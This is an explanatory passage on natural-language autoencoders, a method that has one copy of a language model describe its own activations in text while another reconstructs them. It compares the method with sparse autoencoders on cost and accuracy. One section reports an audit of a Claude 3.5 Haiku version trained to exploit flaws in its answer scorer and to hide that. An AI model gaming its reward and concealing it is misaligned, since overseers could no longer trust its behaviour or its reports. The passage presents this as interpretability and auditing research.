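*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the list of latents with a paragraph of text. The method uses two copies of the language model under study. One receives an activation vector in place of a word and writes a description of it. The other, cut off at the layer the vector came from, reads the description and is trained to reproduce the vector. The training loss is the squared distance between the original vector and the reproduction, as in an SAE.

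Gradients can't pass through written words, so the first model learns by reinforcement learning, which gives higher rewards to descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. Starting from plain copies of the model produced nonsense, so the Anthropic researchers first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each vector. After that stage, the reconstructions typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80%.

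One audit compared natural-language autoencoders with SAEs. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. An AI agent had to find out why the model behaved oddly. Agents with natural-language autoencoders could find the cause without seeing any training data. SAEs didn't reliably help in any setting. They turned up latents for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

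The comparison favoured the new method in one respect. Its two models started as copies of the model under audit, so they had already been trained on the documents that described the flaws, while the SAE was trained only on generic data. The researchers chose this setup because a company auditing its own model would do the same. The result also depended on the layer. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned specific quirks but never the flaws in the scoring.

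The descriptions contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to trust broad themes, especially ones that recur over several tokens, and to check any hypothesis with another method.

The method has almost nothing in common with an SAE trainer except the general idea of an autoencoder. Two other researchers had proposed something similar in 2023, the year SAEs took off. It isn't clear why nobody built it at scale for three years, but the extra effort must be part of the reason, since the method needs reinforcement learning on two full language models. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, that stage took a day and a half on 16 H100s for a single layer, or about $1,150 at $2 per GPU-hour.

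Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. In May 2026, Anthropic published training code and trained models for several open language models, with a Neuronpedia page for trying them out. Outside researchers can therefore use the method without training anything, as they could with Gemma Scope. The method is slow to run because it generates about 500 tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to cover more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript, whereas an SAE could cover the whole transcript.
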